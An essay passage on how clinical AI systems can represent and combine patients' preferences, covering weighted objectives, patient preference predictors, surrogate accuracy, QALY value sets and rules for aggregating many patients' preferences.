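A harder problem is that Φ(H) may not measure a trade-off. If H has a standard normal distribution among patients, as models of this kind often assume, Φ(H) is a patient's percentile. Someone who cares more about efficacy than 80% of other patients do gets a weight of 0.8, which implies she would give up four points of tolerability for one point of efficacy. But she could easily care more about efficacy than most patients do and still refuse that exchange. A few questions asking patients to choose between actual treatments would help set the scale.

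### Outcomes that a patient will not trade

Some preferences do not fit into a weighted sum. Edith says she will accept anything but a nursing home. Suppose the system weights each extra year of life at 0.4 and a nursing home at −10. It would then accept a 5% risk of a nursing home in return for more than 1.25 extra years (0.05 × 10 ÷ 0.4), which Edith might well refuse. A much larger penalty makes the system too cautious. At −1,000, it would give up as much as 2.5 years of her life to lower the risk by one in a thousand.

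A constraint is a better way to represent what Edith wants. The system removes every treatment that carries more than, say, a 2% risk of her ending up in a nursing home, then compares the rest by their weighted scores. The limit can't be zero, because she runs some risk even without treatment, so someone has to ask her how much she would accept. If no treatment meets her limit, the system should tell her so.

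Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against representing absolute clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because a program can violate them when other rewards outweigh the penalty. For example, the AI Clinician's 30-point penalty for hazardous decisions reduced the number of such decisions by only about 6%.

Some reinforcement-learning methods include constraints, but many of these limit only the average harm. Zhao points out that limiting the average may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and suggests that the system may need safeguards on individual actions and a clinician with the authority to overrule it.

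Weighted sums can also miss a compromise. Suppose one treatment scores 0.9 for efficacy and 0.1 for tolerability, another scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.45 for both. With any weights that add up to 1, the third treatment totals 0.45 and at least one of the others totals 0.5 or more, so the system never recommends the third. A patient who could not bear a very poor result on either outcome might still want it. Either a minimum score for each outcome or a formula that rewards balance would solve this. But Lizotte and colleagues note that formulas other than weighted sums are much harder to compute over a series of decisions, and harder to interpret.

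### Outcomes missing from the records

A system can use the weight a patient puts on independence only if it can predict independence. Medical records often lack the data needed for this because clinicians write them to support care, not research. Trials can lack it too. In *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that only 18% of diabetes trials had an outcome important to patients as their main measure. Measuring cholesterol is quick and produces plenty of training data, whereas quality of life, loss of vision and the ability to do everyday tasks take longer to study.

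Researchers who plan to collect such outcomes may not get them from every patient. Laber and colleagues also analysed a depression trial in which physical functioning was an important outcome because the drug was known to cause fatigue and poor coordination. Of the 453 patients in the two groups they compared, 336 had complete measurements of physical functioning.

Better statistical methods can make more use of what trials already record. Bakoyannis (2023), in *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes*, developed a method for trials that follow patients through different stages of an illness such as cancer. It can account for how patients weigh quality against quantity of life, which a measure of survival alone cannot. But the stage of a cancer is only a rough guide to whether someone can live at home. Khan and colleagues suggest involving patients before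 development begins, so that researchers can collect data on the outcomes patients care about. This takes considerable work and has to happen before anyone trains the program.

### Small changes in the objective

A small change to the reward can produce a very different policy, so Zhao argues that researchers should make sensitivity to the reward's definition one of their main analyses. If that happens, Zhao writes, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". Zhao's warning does not include an estimate of how often this happens.

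If a small change in a patient's weights switches the recommended treatment, the patient isn't necessarily harmed. With a weight of 0.70 on efficacy, Hugo would score treatment 2 at 0.59 and treatment 1 at 0.58, so he would lose almost nothing if an error in his weight changed the recommendation. The ranges that Lizotte and colleagues calculate would show him that his weight was close to the switching point.

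Changing how the system defines an outcome is riskier. If designers measured survival at one year instead of 90 days, the treatments' scores and ranking could both change, and patients could not tell this from the original switching points. Designers would have to repeat the analysis under each reasonable definition and tell patients when the recommendation depended on the definition.

### The time it takes to ask

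Zhong and Wang call their use of questionnaires labour-intensive and time-consuming, and APP-RL needs new answers at every stage. Asking only when the answer could change the treatment would save time. In the prostate cancer study, younger men with aggressive tumours did not need a long questionnaire to rule out watchful waiting. When preferences do matter, a system with a known switching point could ask one or two questions about the trade-off the patient faces instead of using a general questionnaire.

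*Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* describes a way to estimate patients' weights without asking them. The method assumes that clinicians try, imperfectly, to do what is best by each patient's own preferences, and it infers the weights that would explain the clinicians' past decisions. The main version covers one decision, two treatments and two outcomes, and the method also performed well in simulations with three outcomes.

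This could save patients a lot of effort, but it depends heavily on how well clinicians understand and follow patients' preferences. If clinicians regularly overestimate how much older patients want to live longer, the program will learn that error as the patients' preference. If treatment does not vary with patients' preferences, as in the trial of older people with advanced cancer described earlier, the program will have almost nothing to learn from. A clinic could check the inferred weights by asking a sample of its patients about their preferences directly.

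## What should a system do when a patient cannot say what matters?

Some patients cannot say what matters to them because they are unconscious, have advanced dementia, or arrive in an emergency that leaves no time for questions. Even at the geriatric clinic in Groningen, which sees outpatients, staff could not use the Outcome Prioritization Tool with 107 of the 350 patients (30.6%).

A patient with dementia may still be able to say what matters most. Of the 82 Groningen patients with cognitive impairment, 43 still gave a single top priority. Their odds of putting longer life first were 2.78 times those of other patients. They may have wanted this more, or some may not have understood that living longer could mean losing their independence. A system could use such an answer, but a clinician should first check what the patient meant.

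### Directives and relatives

*AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, 2025) outlines the procedure hospitals already have for patients who cannot decide. Doctors look first for an advance directive, a document in which people record their wishes while they still can. If there isn't one, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to work out what the patient would have chosen. In an emergency with nobody to ask, doctors act in the patient's best interests.

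Most people never write an advance directive, and many directives don't cover the situation that arises. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who was in a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. Her doctors asked the family whether to stop tube feeding and let her die. She had left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

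Researchers test surrogates by asking people which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, then asking their surrogates to guess the answers. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report their 2006 review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%.

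Talking about these decisions in advance may help less than expected. The 2006 review found no benefit, although two older studies in the dementia review found one. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, earlier research suggests that these conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

Even 68% may overstate surrogates' accuracy, because a guess is often right when nearly everyone wants the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 patient-surrogate pairs on four decisions about a stroke. In the first, surrogates correctly predicted 96% of patients' choices about a clot-dissolving drug, but 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have been more accurate. On the next two decisions, surrogates were right 87% and 74% of the time, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right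 90.5% and 78.5% of the time.

Surrogates also tend to err in particular directions. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 people about hypothetical 85-year-olds who were unconscious and severely ill. Of the respondents, 39.8% endorsed life-sustaining treatment for patients with normal cognition, and 21.5% endorsed it for patients with dementia. Dementia lowered support by 18.6 percentage points even when the patient's directive asked for treatment. The descriptions did not say how severe the dementia was or how likely the patient was to survive, so some respondents may have assumed that treatment would do little good.

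Nicholas, Langa and colleagues found in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* that people tended to choose what they would want for themselves when the patient's wishes were unclear. This matters because relatives' priorities may differ from the patient's. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 51.5% of family members gave priority to longer life, compared with 37.2% of patients, and 65.1% of family members gave priority to independence, compared with 88.1% of patients.

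### Predicting from similar people

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that infers what a patient would want from the preferences of similar people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the data it would need. It would work as follows:

1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various imaginary situations.
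2. A statistical model estimates how these characteristics are related to the answers.
3. When a patient cannot decide, a clinician enters the patient's characteristics and medical situation.
4. The program gives the probability that the patient would want a particular treatment.

Shalowitz and colleagues had already tested a crude version in 2007, with one rule for everybody. The rule predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4%. The scenarios were probably easier than most of those in the 2006 review.

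Two methods can be equally accurate but differ greatly in whom they get wrong. In one American survey, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone would be 75% accurate, but it would be wrong about everyone in the other 25%. Suppose that relatives are right about 80% of the majority and 60% of the minority. Their overall accuracy is also 75% (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6), but most people who want to be kept alive would get their wish.

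*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning, built by Georg Starke and his colleagues. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about each person's preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted these preferences more accurately than the participants' partners did.

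This is a good result against a realistic alternative, but it covers only one decision, and the answers may have been poorly informed. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, who used data from the same Swiss survey, warn that false beliefs about the chance of surviving resuscitation may shape people's stated wishes. A predictor trained on such answers would learn the effects of those beliefs along with people's values.

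### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024, called the P4. Developers would fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. For S, these might include her emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. Answers to a questionnaire or a discrete choice experiment would be more useful, if she had completed one. Developers could give medically relevant material more influence by training the model on it more times.

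Her family or doctors could then ask the model about tube feeding. It would estimate what she would want, how strong and certain that preference was, and how she would want others to decide for her, including how much to involve her family. A P4 might detect signs in S's own writing that she would want tube feeding, even if a group-based predictor estimated that most young women like her would refuse it.

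As of April 2026, no one had completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of this design, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). The paper's best evidence that the design could work comes from outside medicine. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind gave language models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and had the models answer a social survey as each person would. The models matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

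The models' 85% score is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so their raw accuracy is lower. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the models would be right 68% of the time (0.85 × 0.80), the same as the surrogates' figure in the 2006 review. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the surrogates' score would also rise if researchers adjusted it for patients' inconsistency.

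### GPT-4 and kidney offers

A language model can also predict choices from a few earlier choices, without fine-tuning. At the 2026 conference of ISPOR, a health economics society, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues presented *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a test of GPT-4 on decisions about kidney transplants. Each of 605 synthetic patients made six choices, each time between two kidneys that differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would wait. GPT-4 saw one, three or five of a patient's choices and predicted another that the researchers had held back.

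| Earlier choices shown | Correct predictions | GPT-4's average stated confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 75.6 |
| 3 | 78.2% | about 79 |
| 5 | 80.0% | about 79 |

Four more choices raised accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points. The accuracy probably came more from preferences that most patients share, such as wanting a kidney to work normally for longer, than from what GPT-4 learned about each patient.

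Real patients would also be harder to predict. The researchers generated the synthetic patients from a mixed logit model fitted to real patients' answers, so each synthetic patient had fixed weights on the three features, plus random error of a known form. A real patient might misread a question, change her mind halfway through or worry about something the survey left out, such as who would drive her to hospital.

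The number of choices needed also depends on the decision. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, the same researchers tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic cancer patients, whose treatments differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Given five of a patient's earlier choices, GPT-4 predicted correctly only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and given 28 it reached 70.5%. But few people will answer 28 questions about imaginary treatments in case they later lose the ability to decide.

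### Whose decision is it?

Even a correct prediction is not the patient's own decision. This objection is serious when the hospital could have asked the patient, as in Ruth's case. It applies equally to relatives and doctors when no one can ask, because they are also guessing.

People may still care who judges what they would want. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combined four studies and estimated that 54% of patients prefer to have their surrogates decide, though the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 90%. If a woman wants her husband to decide, even if he is sometimes wrong, using a more accurate program instead would override her preference. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in a directive whether to rely on a surrogate or a predictor.

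A better answer is to have a P4 draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, an idea Earp and colleagues credit to two of their critics, Ballantyne and Style. The patient could then correct and sign the draft, which would make it her decision.

It is also unclear what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues now say it should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen otherwise. Their example is a patient who refuses intravenous drugs only because of a morbid fear of needles. But existing tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose, so a high score would not show that a predictor had identified their deeper values. Someone would also have to decide which fears to ignore, since some, such as a fear of living on machines, might be among the patient's values.

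### Treating a person as a type

Critics of group-based predictors say that a decision about S should reflect her own values, whatever other women of her age want. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* calls this a key limitation. Group data predict some preferences better than others. Age, sex and education were a weak guide to people's broad priorities in the surveys described earlier, but the Swiss model that used only demographic facts predicted wishes about resuscitation better than patients' partners did.

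Group data can also carry past injustice into new decisions. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects both historical mistrust and cultural differences. A program that predicted treatment wishes from ethnicity could not distinguish a patient who wanted every treatment from one who feared that doctors would give up on her too soon.

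Personal data reduce this problem but may not remove it. Before they built the Swiss predictor, Starke and Ralf Jox, another critic, pointed out that a fine-tuned model could default to the most common view in its original training text. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on technical choices that developers can test. The test should report accuracy separately for people with unusual preferences, because a model that always gave the majority's answer could still have fairly high average accuracy.

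### Records of care and records of wishes

Health records show what happened to a patient, which may differ from what she wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched their expressed wishes only 30.2% of the time. A program trained on those orders would mostly learn how the hospital treats people.

Social media posts have a different weakness, because people often write them to make an impression. Earp and colleagues reply that people also present themselves favourably when they discuss future care with a doctor, and that developers can use interviews and questionnaires instead. This is a good reply, but with interviews and questionnaires the P4 would lose much of its original appeal, which was using material people had already produced.

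### Mistakes that the patient cannot correct

Ruth can object if a system misjudges her, but S can't, and if S dies as a result, nobody will find out about the mistake. Even patients who recover may have changed their minds because of the illness. Researchers can test predictors on healthy people's answers to imaginary scenarios, or on patients who are close to losing the ability to decide, but neither test shows what an unconscious patient would want now.

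The treatment threshold from the first section, H / (H + B), offers some protection against the worse error. H is the harm of giving a patient treatment she would refuse, and B is the benefit she would lose if doctors withheld treatment she wanted. If B is four times H, the threshold is 20%, so a patient with a predicted 30% chance of wanting treatment should get it, even though she would probably refuse it. If a patient thinks unwanted life support is four times as bad as losing a chance to live, the threshold is 80%.

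This calculation needs accurate probabilities as well as correct guesses. GPT-4's average confidence in the kidney study was close to its accuracy, but the averages can match even if the model is overconfident about some patients and underconfident about others. The patient's ratio of H to B is usually unknown too. Starting a treatment and reviewing it later has an advantage when there is doubt, because doctors can still stop the treatment but cannot reverse a death.

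### The realistic alternative

Some critics would rather improve advance directives than build predictors. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of effort have achieved little, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. This weakens the case for relying on directives alone, but a P4 that requires long interviews with people while they are well faces the same difficulty.

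For a patient with a close family, the realistic alternative to a predictor is a relative who is right perhaps 70% of the time. A predictor with the same accuracy could still help. If their mistakes were independent, the two would agree in 58% of cases and be right in 84% of those (0.49 ÷ 0.58). When they disagreed, each would be right half the time, which would be a reason to look for more evidence. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both are likely to be wrong about patients with unusual wishes.

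Relatives seem willing to use a predictor on these terms. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea but wanted surrogates to control how the predictions were used. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to refuse expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

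The case for prediction is stronger for patients who have neither a directive nor a reliable surrogate. *It takes a village to build a good algorithm* (Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and Gloeckler, 2022) describes a project in Zurich to predict the goals of such patients in intensive care. Without a prediction, these patients depend on doctors' judgement of their interests, and doctors predict patients' wishes less well than relatives do.

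A program like the AI Clinician needs weights on survival, independence and other outcomes to choose doses every few hours, and a yes-or-no prediction about resuscitation would not provide them. If the patient has answered questions about trade-offs between these outcomes before, the program should use her answers. If nobody knows anything about her preferences, it has to use a default based on other people's, and its designers have to choose whose.

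## Whose preferences should count in a shared objective?

Some objectives have to serve many people at once, such as those behind a default for patients nobody can ask, a waiting list for livers, or an alert on a hospital ward. Designers could give each patient a separate alert threshold, but the same few nurses answer all the alarms, so a patient who wants to be checked at a 5% risk of sepsis takes nurses' time from other patients. A drug preselected on the order screen is the same for everyone until the doctor changes it. A company that trains one language model for millions of users gives them all the same starting tendencies.

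A doctor can untick the drug, and a user can tell a language model what she wants. Someone who loses her place on a waiting list cannot correct the result in a similar way, so whoever sets the list's weights needs a stronger justification for having that role.

### Patients or the public

People who have an illness know what it is like without having to imagine it. But many patients have adapted to their condition, so their answers may understate how bad it is for someone who has just fallen ill, and treatments for it would then be given less weight. Most patients know only their own illness, while setting a budget or managing a waiting list often requires comparing several. Each group of patients would also gain if its own condition were given more weight.

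Health agencies in most countries use the general public's preferences instead. The usual reason, given by Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, is that the public pays for health care through taxes and may need it later. A healthy person also doesn't know which illness she will get, so she has little reason to favour one group of patients. But she has to guess what most illnesses are like, and people without a disability tend to underestimate the quality of life with one.

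Devlin and colleagues built a value set for England, a table that gives a number to each state of health in the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire. Interviewers visited randomly selected addresses, and 996 people each completed ten time trade-offs and seven choices between states. Respondents gave the most weight both to pain and to anxiety or depression. The sample left out care homes, so it missed many of the people who know most about losing their independence.

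Germany and Sweden are exceptions, because their agencies recommend using patients' preferences. In *Using the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions Approach*, Schneider, Blankart and colleagues (2024) built a value set from the answers of 122 Germans with rheumatic diseases. These patients also gave pain the most weight, an average of 90 points out of 100, but they gave anxiety and depression the least, 73. In their value set, extreme anxiety or depression lowers the value of a person's health by 0.222, the same amount as severe pain, which is one level below extreme. Inexperience with anxiety or depression probably doesn't explain the low weight, since 74% of the patients had at least some themselves.

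The two studies also differed in country and method, so their results may not mean that patients care less about mental health than the public does. A third value set shows how much such differences can affect the results. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports on interviews with 1,200 members of the British public. The lowest UK value in the table comes from *EQ-5D population norms for England*.

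| | English public | UK public | German patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 996 | 1,200 | 122 |
| Method | Time trade-off and choices between states | Time trade-off | Online ratings (OPUF) |
| Value of the worst state | −0.285 | −0.567 | −0.32 |

The English public's value for the worst state is much closer to the German patients' value than to the UK public's, even though the UK public is mostly English. The choice of method and statistical model may therefore matter as much as the choice between patients and the public.

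A fairer comparison would ask both groups the same questions. *Using the OPUF approach to create a value set for the EQ-HWB-S* comes close to this, with a different questionnaire and 658 participants, including members of the public in Britain and Germany and German patients with diabetes or rheumatic disease. Pain, mobility and daily activities mattered most in every group.

Patients with similar illnesses also disagree. Of the 122 patients with rheumatic diseases, 73% would rather be dead than in the worst state. So a designer who uses patients' preferences still has to combine them.

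### The question the public answers

Value sets have another weakness as a basis for a waiting list. Researchers justify them by saying that the public pays for health care, but they ask people to imagine their own health, not to say how the health service should treat others. The Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that the two questions get different answers. When asked how the health service should care for people at the end of life, many respondents put better quality of life ahead of longer life. But the UK value set, which is based on people's answers about their own health, is likely to favour treatments that lengthen life.

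Value sets also go out of date. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether treatments are good value for the health service in England, never recommended the English set because independent reviewers had concerns about its data and modelling, so it kept using values from the early 1990s. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade body in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that NICE confirmed its switch to the new UK set on 27 August 2026. The new values give relatively more weight than the 1990s ones to anxiety, depression and usual activities, and less to mobility and self-care, although changes to the questionnaire and the interviews may explain part of the shift. A treatment program built on the old values would keep weighting mobility as people did thirty years ago until somebody updated it.

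### The disability objection to QALYs

Researchers use value sets mainly to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Suppose a drug would give ten more years of life to both a man who is otherwise in full health and a woman who uses a wheelchair, and the value set rates her health at 0.6. The drug would give him 10 QALYs and her 6, so a program that ranked patients by QALYs gained would treat him first. Disability campaigners object that this values her life less than his, largely on the basis of guesses by people who have never used a wheelchair.

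Defenders of QALYs reply that treatments for disability count because of this same low value. If her health is valued at 0.6, a treatment that restored her to full health would gain 0.4 QALYs a year. If it were valued at 1, saving her life would count as much as saving his, but restoring her ability to walk would gain no QALYs.

The new UK values for health states are higher on average than the old ones, especially for mild and moderate problems. If the value of a patient's health state rose from 0.6 to 0.75, each extra year of life would count for more, but the yearly gain from a cure would fall from 0.4 to 0.25. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes how the new values would have affected 39 past decisions. The cost of each extra QALY would have fallen by a median of 12% for cancer drugs, but risen by a median of 59% for drugs that treat other conditions, such as migraine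 and psoriasis, without lengthening life. NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, and says it will promote the flexibility its methods already allow.

One solution is to count every added year of life equally and use the value set only for improvements in health. This is a good rule for ranking people, because the wheelchair user and the other patient would each gain ten years. But when choosing one person's treatment, it would treat a year in agony as no worse than a year in comfort, so a designer can use a different rule for that task.

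The objection has affected US law. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration treatment under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, partly because the state had used a telephone survey about living with various impairments to help rank treatments. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the scheme for older and disabled people, from basing coverage on a dollars-per-QALY threshold or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability.

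In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a broader rule. It forbids organisations the department funds, including most hospitals, from denying or limiting care with any measure or tool that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. A program that put the wheelchair user second because of her 0.6 would probably break this rule. Researchers may still calculate QALYs. Only Congress can lift the 2010 ban, but a later administration can rewrite the 2024 rule, so designers need to check that it still applies.

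### Clinicians

Clinicians have seen many patients with the same illness, including those who did badly and can no longer answer a survey. They also know about dangers that patients cannot feel, such as high blood pressure. These are strong reasons to use their estimates of what will happen to a patient.

Clinicians often weigh outcomes differently from patients, which weakens the case for using clinicians' weights in a shared objective. In the four studies that Sathanapally and colleagues pooled for their 2020 review, 64.7% of 510 patients put independence first and 16.9% put staying alive first. Clinicians in the review repeatedly prioritized reducing the risk of death. When 157 Swiss family doctors considered whether to stop some of a frail patient's medicines, 98% called quality of life one of the most important factors and 96% said the same of life expectancy. The doctors didn't have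 to choose between the two, so their answers show little about how they would trade one against the other.

Three of the five studies that measured agreement between patients and clinicians found little of it, but the other two found a lot. In one of those two, 60% of patient-clinician pairs shared at least two of their top three health concerns. All 1,169 patients in that study had both diabetes and high blood pressure, which may have made agreement more likely.

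A doctor in a German focus group described a patient who brought up her vertigo at every visit. The doctor had tried everything and would have ranked vertigo last among the patient's problems. That ranking is a sensible way for a doctor to decide where to spend effort. But if it set the weights in a program's objective, vertigo would count for very little, and the program would assign little value to a new drug that relieved it.

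### Payers, hospitals and developers

One good argument for giving insurers and governments a say in the objective is that money spent on one patient is not available for another. Wachter (2026), in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, imagines an Alzheimer's drug that slows the disease by several months and costs $250,000 a year. A system that considered only the individual patient would recommend it every time. Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks doing this for everyone would bankrupt the country, but that making cost-effectiveness the default would revive public fears of "death panels".

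Organisations also have interests of their own. Wachter's other example is a 45-year-old man with a week of back pain and no warning signs. Guidelines advise against an MRI scan, which is more likely to produce a false alarm than to find anything important. A hospital that earns money from each scan or fears a lawsuit would still benefit from a system that recommended one. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes the head of the Coalition for Health AI as saying that in most American states the health-care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool.

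Insurers have a financial incentive to end care early. *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) describes a lawsuit by patients and families who say that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict, in place of doctors, to predict when rehabilitation or nursing care should end. UnitedHealth denies using it in coverage decisions. A similar case against Humana alleges that a program applied a standard recovery time to people who needed longer. Any average recovery time will be too short for some patients, but an insurer has little reason to correct the error because it saves money on those patients.

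Developers can profit from users' attention. According to Wachter, the chatbots that patients consult are built to keep people using them, which is different from making patients healthier.

A shared objective can legitimately include the limit on spending, because it protects other patients, but not an insurer's profit or a hospital's fear of lawsuits. It is therefore better to set the limit openly, as NICE does when it compares costs with QALYs, than to let an insurer or hospital adjust the weights in private. Wachter also suggests that systems offer doctors several recommendations and explain the trade-offs of each. That would work well for the man with back pain, but it cannot determine which patient should get a liver.

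### Preferences to leave out

Some people have preferences about other people's care. Suppose two patients need the last intensive-care bed. One has five relatives who want him to have it, and the other has no family. If a program added up everyone's preferences, the first patient would get the bed because more people wanted him to have it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what others should get "external" and argued that counting them gives some people more than an equal say, as it would here by adding the five relatives' preferences to the patient's own.

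Some preferences of this kind should count. Many healthy people think the sickest should come first, which is a view about fairness rather than a favour to anyone in particular. NICE makes room for such views by multiplying the QALYs from treatments for the most severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. The Office of Health Economics says its research suggests that these multipliers do not match the public's views well, but that is a reason to measure the views better. A reasonable test for including a preference is whether the person who holds it would accept it as a rule without knowing which patient she would be. Priority for the sickest can pass this test, but the relatives' preference fails it.

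Counting discriminatory preferences, such as wanting immigrants or disabled people to go to the back of the queue, would defeat the purpose of asking everybody, which is to give each person equal standing. The economist John Harsanyi, who thought that morality should be based on people's preferences, still excluded hostile ones such as sadism and envy.

Most discriminatory preferences are harder to spot than these. In the survey of nearly 6,000 people described earlier, dementia lowered support for life-sustaining treatment even when the patient's own directive asked for it. The respondents may have felt no hostility. A designer can avoid much of the problem by asking people only about their own care, and by leaving characteristics such as ethnicity out of questions about priority. Some prejudice will remain, because a person's fear of life in a wheelchair affects how she values such a life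 for herself.

### Samples and panels

Whichever group a designer chooses, only some of its members can take part. The UK study's sample matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and social class. Such matching guards against obvious gaps, but it doesn't guarantee a representative range of preferences, because these kinds of characteristics explained very little of the disagreement in the British OPUF survey. Random selection is a better safeguard, provided most of those selected agree to take part. Even then, a sample of 1,200 would include only one or two people with a disease that affects one person in a thousand.

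Patient panels can help choose the outcomes and check how they are described. The UK research team held structured sessions with patients and members of the public, who helped design the study and interpret its results. A panel can notice, for example, that a questionnaire leaves out fatigue or describes a wheelchair as a tragedy. But a dozen volunteers cannot represent thousands of patients, so panels are less suited to setting the weights.

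For a default treatment or an alert that affects people with one condition, the weights should come from a large sample of people who have it, including some who fell ill recently. They live with the results, and nobody outside the group loses much. When patients with different illnesses compete for the same money or beds, the public has the better claim to set the weights, but its members should first hear from people who live with each condition.

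### Labels for a system's values

Hospitals usually buy AI systems whose defaults someone else has chosen. In early 2026, members of the Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE) project proposed that each system carry a "Values In the Model" label. Isaac Kohane led the paper with the proposal, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) compares the labels to nutrition labels on food.

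A label on a clinical AI system would show whether the system leans towards aggressive or cautious treatment, and whether it puts a patient's autonomy ahead of preventing harm. It would separate values about an individual's care from values about money and scarce resources. Developers would have to state whether they had deliberately trained the system to favour one party, such as a hospital that earns more when patients receive more treatment.

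The rest of the label would come from tests. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would decide what to do in a large set of difficult cases, and testers would compare the system's choices with each group's. In one case, a young woman in hospital with heart problems caused by anorexia refuses food supplements. When clinicians were asked whether to feed her through a tube against her will, 47% gave more weight to her autonomy and 53% to preventing harm. Fourteen language models also disagreed with one another.

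A label like this would help a hospital notice that a system usually favors insurers. It would be less useful to a patient, because a system that agrees with most patients may still disagree with her. The label could also be wrong about the system she uses. GPT-4 gave opposite advice about growth hormone when its instructions changed, so testers would need to examine each system with the hospital's or insurer's instructions. Basu's early measurements suggest that a label would also have to cover each medical field separately.

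It is unclear who could maintain the labels. The RAISE group concluded that no existing organisation has the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. The HMS Center for Bioethics (2025) reports that the group's own conference brought together specialists in all three fields and patient advocates. However, a conference cannot retest every new model. Developers know their systems best, but they also have the most to gain from a favourable label. Some legal experts would make hospitals responsible for vetting the models they use, but Owens and Bettelheim note that hospitals often lack the information to do so.

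The study behind the UK value set offers a possible model. EuroQol, the foundation that licenses the questionnaire, helped fund the study and had a seat on its steering group, so it had an interest in the outcome. A separate team, including experts from outside the project, reviewed the plan, checked the data at set points and looked for errors in the modelling. For the labels, developers could pay a fee and open their systems to testing, while an independent body that includes patients would choose the cases and publish the results.

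## How can many patients' preferences be combined into one objective?

After deciding whose preferences count, a designer has to combine them into one objective. The available rules differ in which option they select and in the assumptions about patients they require.

| Rule | Which option wins | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | The one with the highest average utility | A unit of utility means the same for every patient |
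| Majority vote | The one that most patients prefer to each alternative | The strength of a preference doesn't matter |
| Borda count | The one with the most points, when patients give more points to options they rank higher | Each step in a ranking matters equally |
| Median weights | The one that scores best when each outcome has the middle patient's weight | It makes sense to set each weight separately |
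| Maximin | The one that is best for the worst-off patient | We can tell which patient is worst off |
| Nash product | The one with the highest product of patients' gains over a baseline | Every patient has a meaningful zero, such as no treatment |

Suppose a default drug would raise the utility of 60 patients by 1 each and lower the utility of 40 others by 5 each. Most patients would vote for the drug, but it would lower average utility by 1.4. Maximin would reject the drug even if it harmed only one patient in a million, provided that patient ended up the worst off.

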